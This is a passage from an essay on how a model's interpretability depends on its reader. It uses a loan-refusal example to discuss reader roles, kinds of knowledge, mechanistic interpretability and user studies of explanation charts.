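The refused applicant scores 20 + 40 − 40 − 32 = −12, which is below zero, so the lender still refuses. This version has no decimal weights and gives the same decision as the original for every possible applicant. The earlier points system was also an interpretation in this sense, but only an approximate one. "One fewer missed payment would have been enough" is a local interpretation, because it covers a single case.

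This distinction is useful, but even if interpretability is the ability to provide an interpretation, it depends on who is supposed to understand the result. An interpretation has to be more understandable than what it interprets, and Erasmus and colleagues agree that what the engineer of a network understands may not be understandable to a radiologist or a patient. Someone who dislikes decimals will prefer the version with whole numbers, while a statistician may prefer the original because its score goes straight into the formula for the chance of repayment.

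Páez disagrees almost completely with Erasmus and colleagues about explanation. Erasmus and colleagues think that neural networks can be explained and that understanding something requires an explanation of it. Páez thinks that true explanations of a black box's decisions cannot be obtained, but that people can gain understanding in other ways. A subway map, for example, distorts the distances between stations but still helps passengers understand the network. Both sides still agree that understanding varies with the person, which is all that the second premise requires.

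### A standard reader

Someone can accept all this and still call models interpretable without qualification, by fixing the reader by convention. People call handwriting legible without adding "to someone who can read", and a neat letter in Greek is legible even though most people cannot read Greek. Similarly, people call salt soluble, even though it does not dissolve in cooking oil, because they assume the solvent is water.

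Nyrup and Robinson make a similar comparison with size. A person of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but people can settle the matter objectively once they know which standard applies. Likewise, once someone has fixed the reader and the purpose, whether a model is interpretable depends on the model and not on anyone's opinion. The loan formula is interpretable to people who remember their school algebra, even if a particular applicant has forgotten it.

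We can call a substance "soluble" without naming the liquid because everyone assumes water, but machine learning has no reader whom everyone assumes when a model is called "interpretable". An engineer may mean interpretable to another engineer, a hospital may mean interpretable to a doctor, and a loan applicant will probably assume it means interpretable to someone like them. A lender that calls its model interpretable can therefore be right by its own standard and still mislead nearly everyone who reads the claim. Using a standard reader is a good solution only if the lender says who that reader is.

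### Readers who learn, die or disagree

If every child learned to read network weights at school, a network that nobody could understand before would become clear to any adult, although none of its weights had changed. This is hard to explain if interpretability belongs to the model alone. Someone who defines interpretability by a standard reader can reply that the standard has changed, just as the meaning of "tall" would change if everybody grew.

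Interpretability would still depend partly on the model in this society. Reading out all of ResNet's parameters would take many months, however good someone's schooling was. To go faster, people would have to take in many weights at a glance, as fluent readers take in whole words, and even then they would finish the loan formula sooner.

The example also shows that the second premise depends on how much learning "understands" allows for. The refused applicant could take a course in machine learning. If a model is interpretable to everyone who could understand it after any amount of study, differences in what people know now matter much less. But an applicant may have only a few weeks to challenge a refusal. Humphreys's definition deals with this by specifying a time. Nyrup and Robinson add that changing the system or improving the audience's abilities is sometimes better than providing more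 information.

Suppose an engineer built a lender's model in a private notation, was the only person who understood it, and has died. If "a human" means "at least one human", the model stopped being interpretable when the engineer died, although nothing in the computer changed. That sounds odd, but a woman can likewise become a widow when her spouse dies on another continent.

Egyptian hieroglyphs are a real example of this. Nobody could read them for well over a thousand years, until Champollion worked out how in the 1820s. They were decipherable all along, but a traveller in 1700 could not have learned anything from them. Somebody may eventually decipher the engineer's model too, but an official who has to inspect it next week needs someone who can already read it.

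Finally, suppose a lender is choosing between the loan formula and a model that finds the five most similar past borrowers and grants the loan if at least three of them repaid. A loan officer who is used to comparing applicants with remembered cases finds the second model obvious and the formula baffling. A statistician finds the formula obvious and objects that the second model doesn't show how much a missed payment counts against an applicant. We therefore can't say which model is more interpretable without specifying which of these readers we mean.

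This is a serious problem for the single score that Atakishiyev and colleagues want. It may also explain why Doshi-Velez and Kim found it hard to compare models with few features to models with few prototypes. Other comparisons do not depend on the reader in this way. The officer and the statistician would both find the three-feature formula easier than one with 10,000 features, and it is hard to imagine anyone who would not. When every plausible reader would agree, people can call one model more interpretable than another without naming an audience. I suspect such cases are the main reason interpretability seems to belong to the model.

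### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network by identifying the parts and steps of its internal computation, seems the best candidate for a kind of interpretability that doesn't depend on the reader. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes it as using strategies from the life sciences to uncover how a complex AI system is organised. Researchers might be able to do this without deciding who will read their explanation, just as a biologist can when discovering how the heart pumps blood.

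Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the neural network itself and not the larger system around it, such as a chatbot that can also search the web.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real things and not to convenient fictions.
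- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows an unbroken chain of causes from the input to the output. A correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough.
- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show that it is wrong.

None of these conditions involves a reader. In the bigger loan model, one neuron computes 2 × missed payments − 0.1 × income, with negative results replaced by zero. Someone might propose that it detects applicants with two or more missed payments. It should then give a positive result for an applicant with two missed payments and an income of 40, but it gives zero, so the proposal is wrong regardless of who reads it.

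Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Zhou and Danks use the function x² − y², which can illustrate the difference. With x = 5 and y = 3, one network might square both numbers and subtract, which gives 25 − 9 = 16. Another might multiply their sum by their difference, which gives 8 × 2 = 16. Zhou and Danks point out that a person affected by the output doesn't need to know which method the network uses. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation that describes squaring the numbers would be unfaithful to the second network, even though the explanation always gives the right answer.

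Yet they also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts, the kinds of explanation the interpreter finds easy, and the interpreter's goal. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer it roughly. Even the research methods involve human assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, splits a network's internal activity into simpler components. Researchers who use one assume that only a few components are active at a time and that these add together.

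The two claims are compatible if the four conditions determine which explanations are acceptable and the reader's concepts and aims determine which of those is best. A road atlas and a hiking map can both be accurate, but which is better depends on whether someone is driving or walking.

However, a complete list of a network's weights and operations seems to meet all four conditions, even though nobody would understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can exclude the list because they regard explanations as compressed descriptions that help people understand. But then the definition depends on a reader, through the word "explanation".

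The ontic condition causes a harder problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with ones that use idealisations to make something understandable, even if the idealisations correspond to nothing real. Some readers may be able to follow only the second kind, so the best explanation for a loan applicant might be unacceptable in mechanistic interpretability. The two claims are compatible for a given reader only if that reader can understand at least one acceptable explanation.

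There may be networks that no human can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network uses it and nobody can translate it into human terms. They think the field depends on such concepts being few or unimportant, and they call this hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as memory devices. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, offer no argument for it, and leave defining the class of systems to later work.

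If the strong form is true, every network in that class is interpretable to a human with enough time and help, so calling one of them "interpretable" in that sense would not distinguish it from the others. The refused applicant would still have only a few weeks and what they remembered from school to understand the network.

### From the audience to the question

A reader can understand every part of an explanation and still not have an answer to their question. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, begins with a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same feature attribution and disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers usually judge feature attributions by their faithfulness, their sparsity (how few features they show) and their stability (how little they change between similar cases or repeated runs). These measures reveal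 little about whether an attribution answers the reader's question.

The paper's proposal is "hospitable" interpretability. Instead of looking for one better explanation, or writing a separate one for each audience, a developer would keep a single record of the decision. Several legitimate questions would each have a marked answer in it, and the record would show where the answers diverge. For the refused applicant, it might look like this:

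| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How did the model reach its score? | 1 + 2 − 2 − 1.6 = −0.6. The debt ratio took off the most. |
| What change would have been enough for approval? | One missed payment fewer, a debt ratio of 0.35 or less, or an income of 52 or more. |
| Would the same person have got the loan in another postcode? | No. The three-feature model does not use postcodes. |

The first two answers seem to conflict. Showing both, each labeled with the question it answers, makes an applicant less likely to mistake the second for a ranking of the features.

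Nyrup and Robinson treat explanation as depending on a purpose, and they note that stressing a different word in a question can change its answer. "Why did you close *the window*?" is about the choice of the window, while "Why did you *close* the window?" is about closing it. The proposal for hospitable interpretability applies this idea to the design of the record. It also gives a second reason to doubt that interpretability belongs to the model alone, which would hold even if everyone had the same knowledge. In the society where every child learns to read weights, applicants would still ask what they should change, and officials would ask whether the lender was fair.

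Each answer still has to be in words that the person asking understands, so a definition has to specify the reader as well as the question. Someone must also decide which questions are legitimate. A lender that did not want to discuss postcodes could leave out that row, and every remaining answer would still be faithful, clear and correctly marked.

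## What familiarity with machine learning consists of

Dividing the readers of an explanation into experts and lay people doesn't work in the loan case, because the people involved may be expert in different things. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may never have trained a model, and the data scientist who trained this one may never have met a borrower. Both may know less than the applicant about why two payments were missed.

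### Six roles in a loan decision

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort people by what they have to do with a system instead of by expertise. They name six roles, and a loan application is one of their examples:

- **Creators** build or own the system. The lender's developers want to improve it, so they need to know what causes its mistakes.
- **Operators** enter the application and receive the output. These are customer-facing staff, who want to enter the right facts and pass on a useful answer.
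- **Executors** decide what to do with the output. At a lender they are usually senior employees, who set the rules that customer-facing staff apply. They want those decisions to be good ones.
- **Decision-subjects** are the applicants. They want to know why the lender refused them, either to challenge the refusal or to get a different answer next time.
- **Data-subjects** are the past borrowers whose records trained the model. They may not know this. Those who do may want to find out how their records affect other people, or ask the lender to delete them.
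- **Examiners** are regulators and ombudsmen, who may want to try altered applications and see how the output changes.

One person can have several roles. A past borrower who applies again is both a data-subject and a decision-subject.

Tomsett and colleagues point out that these people's aims can clash. A lender may worry that applicants who understand the model well will game it, for instance by asking for higher card limits to lower their debt ratio. A company that sold the lender its model may want to keep the workings secret, while an examiner wants to see them. Seeing similar past borrowers may help staff, but those borrowers may object to strangers reading their records. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a system's owner could give each role access to different explanations.

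Some conflicts are about time. An examiner investigating a complaint needs the explanation that applied on the day of the refusal, but the developers want to keep improving the model. The lender must therefore store its old explanations or be able to recreate them exactly. Deleting a past borrower's record would not change the weights in the loan formula until the lender retrained it, but could immediately change a model that compares each applicant with the five most similar past borrowers.

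### What people know and what they need

A person's role is a poor guide to what they know. One examiner may be a former data scientist and another a lawyer, and they could not use the same report equally well. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that classifying people by role mixes up their knowledge with their needs. They also criticize novice-to-expert scales for ignoring what people learn from experience.

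They propose three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge is the theory found in textbooks. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory, which people learn by using tools. Personal knowledge comes from someone's own life and is hard to write down. People can hold each kind about machine learning, about the subject of the data, or about the wider setting, which Suresh and colleagues call the milieu. Here is how the grid might look for three people in the loan case:

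| Subject and kind of knowledge | Data scientist | Loan officer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, formal | How training sets the weights | None | None |
| Machine learning, instrumental | Trains models with standard software | Works with the model's scores every day | None |
| Machine learning, personal | Has learned to distrust a test score that looks too good | Has noticed which applicants the model seems to misjudge | None |
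| Lending, formal | A short course on credit risk | Professional training in credit assessment | None |
| Lending, instrumental | Searches the lender's database | Reads credit reports | Uses a banking app |
| Lending, personal | None | Remembers borrowers who recovered after missing payments | Knows that one payment failed because of the bank's own error |
| Wider setting, formal | None | Has studied the rules against discrimination | Teaches history, including the history of housing discrimination |
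| Wider setting, instrumental | Has built a system that recommends films | Uses a voice assistant | Uses a voice assistant |
| Wider setting, personal | Grew up in another country | Knows which local employers are cutting jobs | Has neighbours whom lenders have refused |

This applicant is a lay person in machine learning, but is the only one of the three who knows about the bank's error. Without that error, the lender would have granted the loan. The data scientist could not discover the error by studying the formula. Suresh and colleagues argue more generally that people with little machine learning background may have the personal knowledge needed to find a model's errors.

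People can also apply knowledge from one subject to another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical staff wanted a basic introduction to AI but already understood from experience with other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect. Similarly, a loan officer who has seen mistakes in credit reports may be suspicious of a model's score.

Suresh and colleagues treat needs separately from knowledge in their framework, and list seven objectives, such as improving a model, learning about a subject and contesting a decision. An applicant, a lawyer and an activist may all want to contest the same refusal, though they know very different things. A data scientist whose mortgage application is refused has an applicant's needs but knows more about machine learning than most applicants.

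Of the 58 papers about interpretability and its users to which the framework was applied, 23 discussed people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning, but only four discussed people with formal knowledge of the wider setting. Twenty-one papers discussed improving a model, and seven discussed contesting a decision. The sample excluded papers that barely mentioned users, so it probably overstates how much papers in the field discuss them.

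The grid shows what kinds of knowledge a reader has, but not how much of each. Two loan officers with identical entries could still differ in whether they can follow a particular chart. The grid is therefore more useful for noticing which readers a lender has overlooked than for predicting who will understand an explanation.

### How expertise changes the units

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that knowledge matters because people group pieces of information into "cognitive chunks", and their experience with a task affects which chunks they have. A clinician, for example, may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders.

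Suppose a borrower's payment record has six monthly entries: on time, 30 days late, 60 days late, 90 days late, on time, on time. Someone who has never read a credit report has to remember all six, but a loan officer sees a single event, in which the borrower fell behind for three months and then caught up. Similarly, the officer may group a model's dozen features into three: income, debt and payment history.

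This would explain why, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, a specialist may prefer a larger model that confirms familiar facts, since the specialist needs little effort to understand the extra features. A loan officer who is sure that a steady job matters may distrust the three-feature loan model because it leaves out employment. Even if Doshi-Velez and Kim are right, a model that confirms an officer's beliefs may be wrong in the same ways the officer is.

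Chunks can also mislead. The loan officer sees the three late entries in the six-month record as one event, but a model that counts each entry as a missed payment subtracts 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from the score instead of 0.8. An officer who assumed that the model grouped the entries the same way would overestimate the score by 1.6, enough to mistake a refusal for an approval.

The number of chunks a reader can handle may depend on their form. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a prototype can contain much more information than a feature, so people may be able to handle fewer prototypes than features. An explainer can give readers a new chunk by defining it. For example, a lender could tell the applicant that "card use" means the share of their card limits they have used, and then refer to card use throughout the letter.

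Another approach is to take chunks from specialists. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents a collection of explanation methods from IBM. One method trains a model on past decisions and the reasons specialists gave for them, so that it can produce both a decision and a reason for a new case. In an example about employees who may resign, the reason "not being paid competitively" covers several rules that vary with the job and department. A manager can understand that reason at once. However, a reason learned from specialists may not reflect how the model arrived at its prediction.

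### One refusal, four explanations

The refused applicant has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments. The lender could give a data scientist this explanation:

> Score −0.6. Estimated probability of repayment 0.35, cut-off 0.5. Contributions: constant +1.0, income +2.0, debt ratio −2.0, missed payments −1.6.

The reader has to know what the constant is, how a score becomes a probability and what the contributions are measured from. The lender has not explained why training produced these weights or what the applicant could do about them.

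Which inputs helped or hurt this applicant depends on the starting point. A loan officer might well conclude that income helped and that the debt ratio did the most harm, which is true only when starting from zero. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 60, a debt ratio of 0.3 and 0.5 missed payments, which gives a score of 2.4. Compared with that person, the refused applicant loses 1 point for income, 0.8 for the debt ratio and 1.2 for missed payments, so income is now a disadvantage and missed payments do the most harm. A data scientist would probably ask which starting point the lender had used, but few other readers would know there was a choice.

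A loan officer might receive this instead:

> Decline. Two delinquencies and 50% utilisation on an income of 40,000. Of the ten most similar past borrowers, six defaulted.

Here the reader must know that a delinquency is a late or missed payment and that utilisation is the share of available credit in use. Arya and colleagues recommend similar past cases for loan officers who want to check whether a model's recommendation is justified. The lender has left out the weights, how it measured similarity, and the fact that the model never compared the applicant with these ten people. A data scientist unfamiliar with the model could mistake the last sentence for a description of how the model works, and the applicant could believe the lender was punishing them for what strangers did.

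According to *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019), hearing that one applicant's credit score was similar to another's might help an AI engineer but would be of little use to the applicant. Suresh and colleagues, however, think that examples may help people "see themselves" in the data. Whether such comparisons help applicants may depend on whether they include any details about the other borrowers.

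The applicant's letter could be:

> We refused your application because you have missed two payments and are using half of the credit available on your cards. We would have approved it if you had missed only one payment, or owed 3,500 on your cards instead of 5,000, or earned 52,000 a year instead of 40,000.

To understand the letter, the applicant has to know what counts as a missed payment and whether the lender means income before or after tax. The letter leaves out the formula and does not explain that each change would have been enough only if everything else stayed the same. Another applicant who saw it might think that 52,000 was the minimum income for everybody. By mentioning the amount owed instead of the debt ratio, the lender also avoids revealing that raising the card limits from 10,000 to about 14,300 would have worked too.

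The letter gives both the main reasons for the refusal and some changes that would have reversed it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats these as two types of explanation that highlight particular features. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) warns that a counterfactual explanation can be true and still hide an unfair bias, because it leaves out some relevant factors. For example, the lender refused one applicant because its model subtracted a point for their postcode. The lender could truthfully write that an income of 56 instead of 40 would have been enough, without mentioning that 40 would have been enough at another address.

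Finally, an auditor might get this report:

> Version 4 of the model takes income, debt ratio and missed payments as inputs. Rerunning the stored version on this application gives the same score, −0.6. This year the lender refused 52% of applicants from the north of the city and 31% of those from the south.

The auditor needs to know what an input and a model version are. The report omits what the applicant could change and why the two refusal rates differ. An applicant from the north could easily conclude that they were refused because of their address, which is false because the model does not use addresses. A data scientist could conclude from the list of inputs that the area has nothing to do with the results, which would also be premature. Suresh and colleagues consider an explanation of a loan model incomplete if it ignores how differences in the data arose. One of their examples is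 redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, whose effects may still show in people's incomes and payment records.

Every figure in these four explanations could be correct, so checking the explanations for faithfulness would not reveal any of the misunderstandings, which come from what each reader adds.

### Why explanations suit the people who write them

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argue that most AI researchers build explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. They borrow the idea from Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software design on programmers who design for people like themselves. Their evidence is a small survey that they call merely illustrative. Of 17 relevant papers on a workshop's reading list, they found only one that built its method on social science research about explanation. Testing with people would have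 made sense for 14 of the papers, and four included it.

Larger surveys also found that most researchers did not test their methods on people, although the figures vary a great deal. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search and could confirm that 128 of them, or 0.7%, had tested their methods on people. This figure is almost certainly too low, because the search missed any study whose title and abstract did not contain one of the chosen phrases. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated their methods with users.

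The tests that researchers did run were not always informative. Suh and colleagues found that some amounted to asking people whether they thought a method was explainable. Many papers did not report the participants' expertise, education or relationship to the researchers. If the participants were colleagues from the same laboratory, a good result shows mainly that the explanation suits people with backgrounds similar to the researchers' own.

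Even considerate researchers may find it hard to notice that "score" and "weight" are technical terms when they use them every day, and the first people to try a new chart are usually colleagues who know the terms too. Suresh and colleagues observe that methods with no stated audience often end up clearest to the people who build them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* explains that engineers may hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent, while the decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change if they did something differently.

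A bank had a similar problem with readers who knew a good deal about statistics. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 finance professionals. One of them had built charts with SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, to explain a model that scored potential customers. Business colleagues could not follow the charts because they were used to regression coefficients, which are weights like the 0.8 on missed payments. The interviewee had to sort the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex effect. This is one person's recollection, but it shows why "some machine learning background" is a poor description of a reader, since these colleagues could read one standard tool and not another.

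Miller and colleagues believe that research on how people explain things to each other would help. One of its main findings is that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Suppose the refused applicant asks why the lender approved their brother, who has the same income and debt ratio but only one missed payment. The answer is the applicant's second missed payment. The debt ratio lowered the applicant's score more than that payment did, but it lowered the brother's score by the same amount, so it doesn't explain the difference. A developer who lists every contribution gives the applicant the right answer along with several irrelevant ones.

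### What specialists need

Specialists still need explanations written for them, even when the applicant has one. Sheh and Monteath (2026) reply directly to Miller and colleagues in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, which cites nothing later than 2018. They accept that explanations should suit their audience, but argue that AI practitioners, software engineers and domain experts have stricter requirements for where the information comes from. An explanation may come from the process that produced the decision, or from someone who watched the system from outside and found an account that fits what they saw, and users may be unable to tell which they have been given.

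For some purposes, it doesn't matter much whether an explanation is true. Sheh and Monteath think that a service robot can give its user a plausible reason for an odd movement, and that a reason the user will accept may even be better than the true one. But people who investigate an accident or check whether a system obeys the law need the true reason. They may be the least demanding about presentation, since they are willing to work hard to understand.

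Specialists may also need to know how training produced the model. Some readers need only know that missed payments lowered the score by 1.6, but a developer who suspects that the weight is wrong must find out which past borrowers' data produced it. Sheh and Monteath complain that researchers who study explanation largely overlook this need.

A format that specialists like is not always useful to them. Suppose a lender's real rule is to approve anyone whose income is greater than their debts. A decision tree that tests one number at a time can only approximate this rule with a long series of income and debt cutoffs. An engineer can trace every step of the tree and still not see the rule.

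Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, find a similar problem in current research on neural networks. A developer trying to fix a failure gets little help from being told that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", even though the developer knows what a layer is. This complicates the claim that researchers explain for themselves, because an explanation can fully match its makers' knowledge and still not meet their needs. That is a good reason to treat knowledge and needs separately, as Suresh and colleagues do.

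Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether it changes the decisions people make outside the field. They want researchers to state who can act on a finding, what that person can do and where the action is likely to work. For example, a developer might remove bad training data, a clinician might check a model's reasoning against medical knowledge, and an auditor might enforce a rule. They do not demand this of all research, since exploratory work may become useful later.

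They rate proposed actions on how concrete they are and how well someone has tested them. The advice in the applicant's letter, "owe 3,500 instead of 5,000," is concrete because a person can act on it. Whether it is also well tested depends on what happens to people who follow it. If the lender retrains its model before an applicant reapplies, the applicant may pay off 1,500 and be refused again.

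Naming an audience also does not ensure that the audience can understand. Orgad and colleagues treat understandability as separate from faithfulness and want researchers to test it. Their list of audiences includes "end users", who may trust a model's output, override it or adjust their own behaviour. The refused applicant can only adjust their own behaviour, because the lender uses the model.

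## Experiments on readers with and without a machine learning background

Researchers have shown the same explanations to people with and without a machine learning background to find out how much that background matters. These comparisons are harder to interpret than the apartment experiments because researchers can't randomly assign the background, and people who have studied machine learning may also be more comfortable with numbers or more used to new technology. Most of the studies recorded what people thought of the explanations, and only a few tested whether people understood them.

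### Three robots that behave identically

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) made one of the most detailed comparisons in *The Who in XAI*. They recruited 96 undergraduates on an AI course at an American university and 83 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. The students had to score at least four out of five on a short knowledge test, and the workers had to report no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education.

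Participants imagined that they were stuck on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing. The robots took exactly the same actions and differed only in what appeared beside them:

- One gave reasons for its actions in chatty English.
- One only stated each action, such as "I will move right".
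- One showed a list of numbers without labels.

The numbers were Q-values, which are a trained program's estimates of how good each available action is. The program takes the action with the highest value, so if the values for five actions are 1.3, −2.1, −9.0, −10.0 and 2.1, the robot takes the fifth. Someone who knows which number belongs to which action can predict the move, but can't tell from the numbers why the fifth action is better than the first. All three robots chose their actions by the same method, so none was more intelligent than the others.

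Participants ranked the robots on five qualities and explained their rankings. The robot that gave reasons ranked first overall in both groups. The table shows which of the other two robots each group preferred. The p-value in brackets is the chance of a difference at least this large if the group had no real preference. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

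| Quality | Students on the AI course | People with no AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Statements (0.002) | Statements (below 0.001) |
| Confidence in the robot | No significant difference (0.869) | Statements (0.014) |
| Intelligence | Numbers (0.011) | No significant difference |
| Friendliness | Statements (below 0.001) | Statements (below 0.001) |
| Deserving a second chance | No significant difference (0.902) | Statements (0.003) |

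The students found the numbers harder to understand than the statements, yet ranked the robot that showed numbers as more intelligent. Some took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work, although the other two robots also used algorithms. Others thought they could use the numbers to diagnose faults once they learned what they meant. A small minority worked out that the robot took the action with the highest number. Even fewer guessed what the numbers measured, although the class had already taken exams on this kind of program.

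The numbers also impressed some of the people with no AI knowledge, but for a different reason. One of them judged the robot intelligent because its output was impossible to understand. Most of this group still preferred the plain statements on the other four qualities. The statements let them confirm that the robot was doing what it announced. This information is limited but useful, since a robot that announced a move to the right and went left would be faulty.

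A lender could produce the same effect by sending out "1.0, 2.0, −2.0, −1.6" with no labels. A data scientist might guess that these are contributions to a score and add them up to get −0.6. They couldn't tell which number stood for missed payments, but they might feel they had learned more than someone told only of the refusal.

For intelligence, a significant preference in one group and none in the other does not establish that the groups differ. When Ehsan and colleagues compared the groups directly, the online workers ranked the robot with statements higher than the students did (p = 0.031), but the students did not rank the robot with numbers significantly higher than the online workers did (p = 0.178). Across all five qualities together, the students' odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher rank were about 2.15 times those of the online workers, which is better evidence that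 the students favoured numbers.

The study also cannot show that the AI course caused these differences. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that students and online workers may differ in how much they use AI or how familiar they are with technology. The students were still learning, and people who build models for a living might have been less impressed by unlabelled numbers.

### Data scientists who trusted faulty charts

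Practising data scientists also trust displays they do not understand. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people who used two popular tools for explaining models (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020). They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built those problems into a task based on 1994 US census records, in which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000.

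One of the problems was missing data. For a tenth of the high earners, the researchers replaced their ages with the average, 38, as a data scientist might do if the real ages were missing. The model then learned that people aged 38 were especially likely to earn a lot. A lender would have the same problem if it lost the incomes of some past borrowers who had repaid and filled in an average of 60. An income of exactly 60 would then look safer than 59 or 61. A model with a flexible curve for income could learn this pattern, but the three-feature loan formula couldn't, because its score changes with income in a straight line.

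Eleven data scientists explored the records and a model. Six had a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, the type Caruana and colleagues had used on the pneumonia data. The other five had SHAP charts for a different model of similar accuracy. Everyone received a short tutorial. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed something wrong with the ages, and only one noticed that three differently worded job categories all meant a federal employee. Even so, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

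One participant could not explain the peak at 38 but decided that it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. Another ran a separate statistical test, found the same pattern and was reassured. The test used the same faulty data as the chart, so it was bound to show the same pattern.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with at least some machine learning experience. About half saw correct charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Both groups answered questions such as which feature came third about equally well, since this only required reading the chart.

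The false charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable. They did not make people significantly less confident in the explanations, which is odd because the researchers had falsified the explanations. They also did not significantly change people's ratings of whether the model was ready to use. Across all conditions, about two thirds of participants rated it favourably.

Few participants could explain the score on each chart's axis. Only 5.6% described it accurately for charts of a single prediction, and 1.9% did for the two other types of chart. About half did not understand the scores at all, and often mistook them for the model's predictions or the true answers. On a similar chart for the refused loan applicant, missed payments would have a bar of −1.6. A reader could mistake this for the model's prediction, when it is only one contribution to it.

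These percentages may slightly understate what people understood. Many people just repeated the axis title, and some of them may have understood more than they took the time to write in a 44-minute survey. Kaur and colleagues say they found it hard to separate a general understanding of the charts from a deeper understanding of the scores.

People who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience also tended to be less willing to deploy the model, but the link between experience and doubts about the model was weak (a correlation of −0.27, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one), and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. One person with only two months' experience was worried by the peak in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw nothing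 wrong with a set of rearranged charts.

### Later comparisons of novices and experts

The 2020 results may not describe today's data scientists, who have had several more years to get used to these tools. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested ten machine learning experts and ten novices on DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. Participants produced and analysed three types of chart. For the loan model, the first would show how the chance of repayment changes with income, the second how much accuracy falls if the incomes are shuffled among applicants, and the third how much each feature contributed to one applicant's result.

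At least 80% of participants succeeded at each task. The success rate was lowest for the chart of contributions to a single result, the type most relevant to a refused applicant. Abarca and colleagues did not report success separately for novices and experts, so the study doesn't show whether the experts understood more.

Novices rated the explanations more favourably than experts, who more often found them incomplete or short of detail. With only 20 people, this difference was not significant (p = 0.082), but it is consistent with the 2020 survey, in which experienced people were more cautious. Experts may rate an explanation lower because they know what it leaves out, so they may have understood it better than novices who rated it higher.

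*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a 2023 study by Zöller and colleagues of how well people understood a system that builds models automatically. Among the 36 participants, who had varied expertise, only the machine learning experts gained a better understanding of how the system learned. This is plausible, because an explanation of training has to refer to test scores, settings and the like, which other people have never had to think about, whereas an explanation of a single loan refusal can refer to debts and missed payments, which most applicants know from their own lives.

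### Experts in the subject

People can also be experts in the subject a model is used on, which is a separate part of Suresh and colleagues' knowledge grid. In *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024) interviewed 39 people about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Thirteen were professional or amateur mushroom experts. The rest were students, some used to analysing data and others from the social sciences and humanities. The participants thought aloud as they looked at slides with summaries of the data, LIME and SHAP charts, rules and counterfactual explanations.

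The mushroom experts all said that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species. Many of them speculated about how the model identified the species, although it only classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Some gave up on the slides and talked about mushroom biology instead. According to Bobek and colleagues, some of these experts could not follow the charts, and others thought them useless for identifying a species. The experts also expressed feeling overwhelmed much more often than the students did.

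Domain knowledge therefore helped these readers ask good questions, but did not always help them find the answers. They could criticise the data for lacking information that a mushroom picker needs, much as a doctor could object to the asthma rule. But the model classified 99.97% of the mushrooms in this dataset correctly, and an expert who talks about species instead of reading the chart will not find out how it did so, or whether its method would fail on mushrooms picked in a forest.

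Students used to data analysis talked more than the other students about whether the charts were comprehensible, and also expressed more confusion. Bobek and colleagues counted how often people raised a subject, and someone who knows how a chart should work may have more to say about what is wrong with it, so the counts don't show that these students understood less.

A very small study gives a clearer picture of what a subject expert may be missing. In *XALIGN* (October 2026), Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues showed a new display to three specialists. Two were visualisation experts who knew methods for explaining models, and the third worked with weather data. The machine learning model's task was to classify whether ice in clouds appeared in a weather forecasting model, in real observations or in both.

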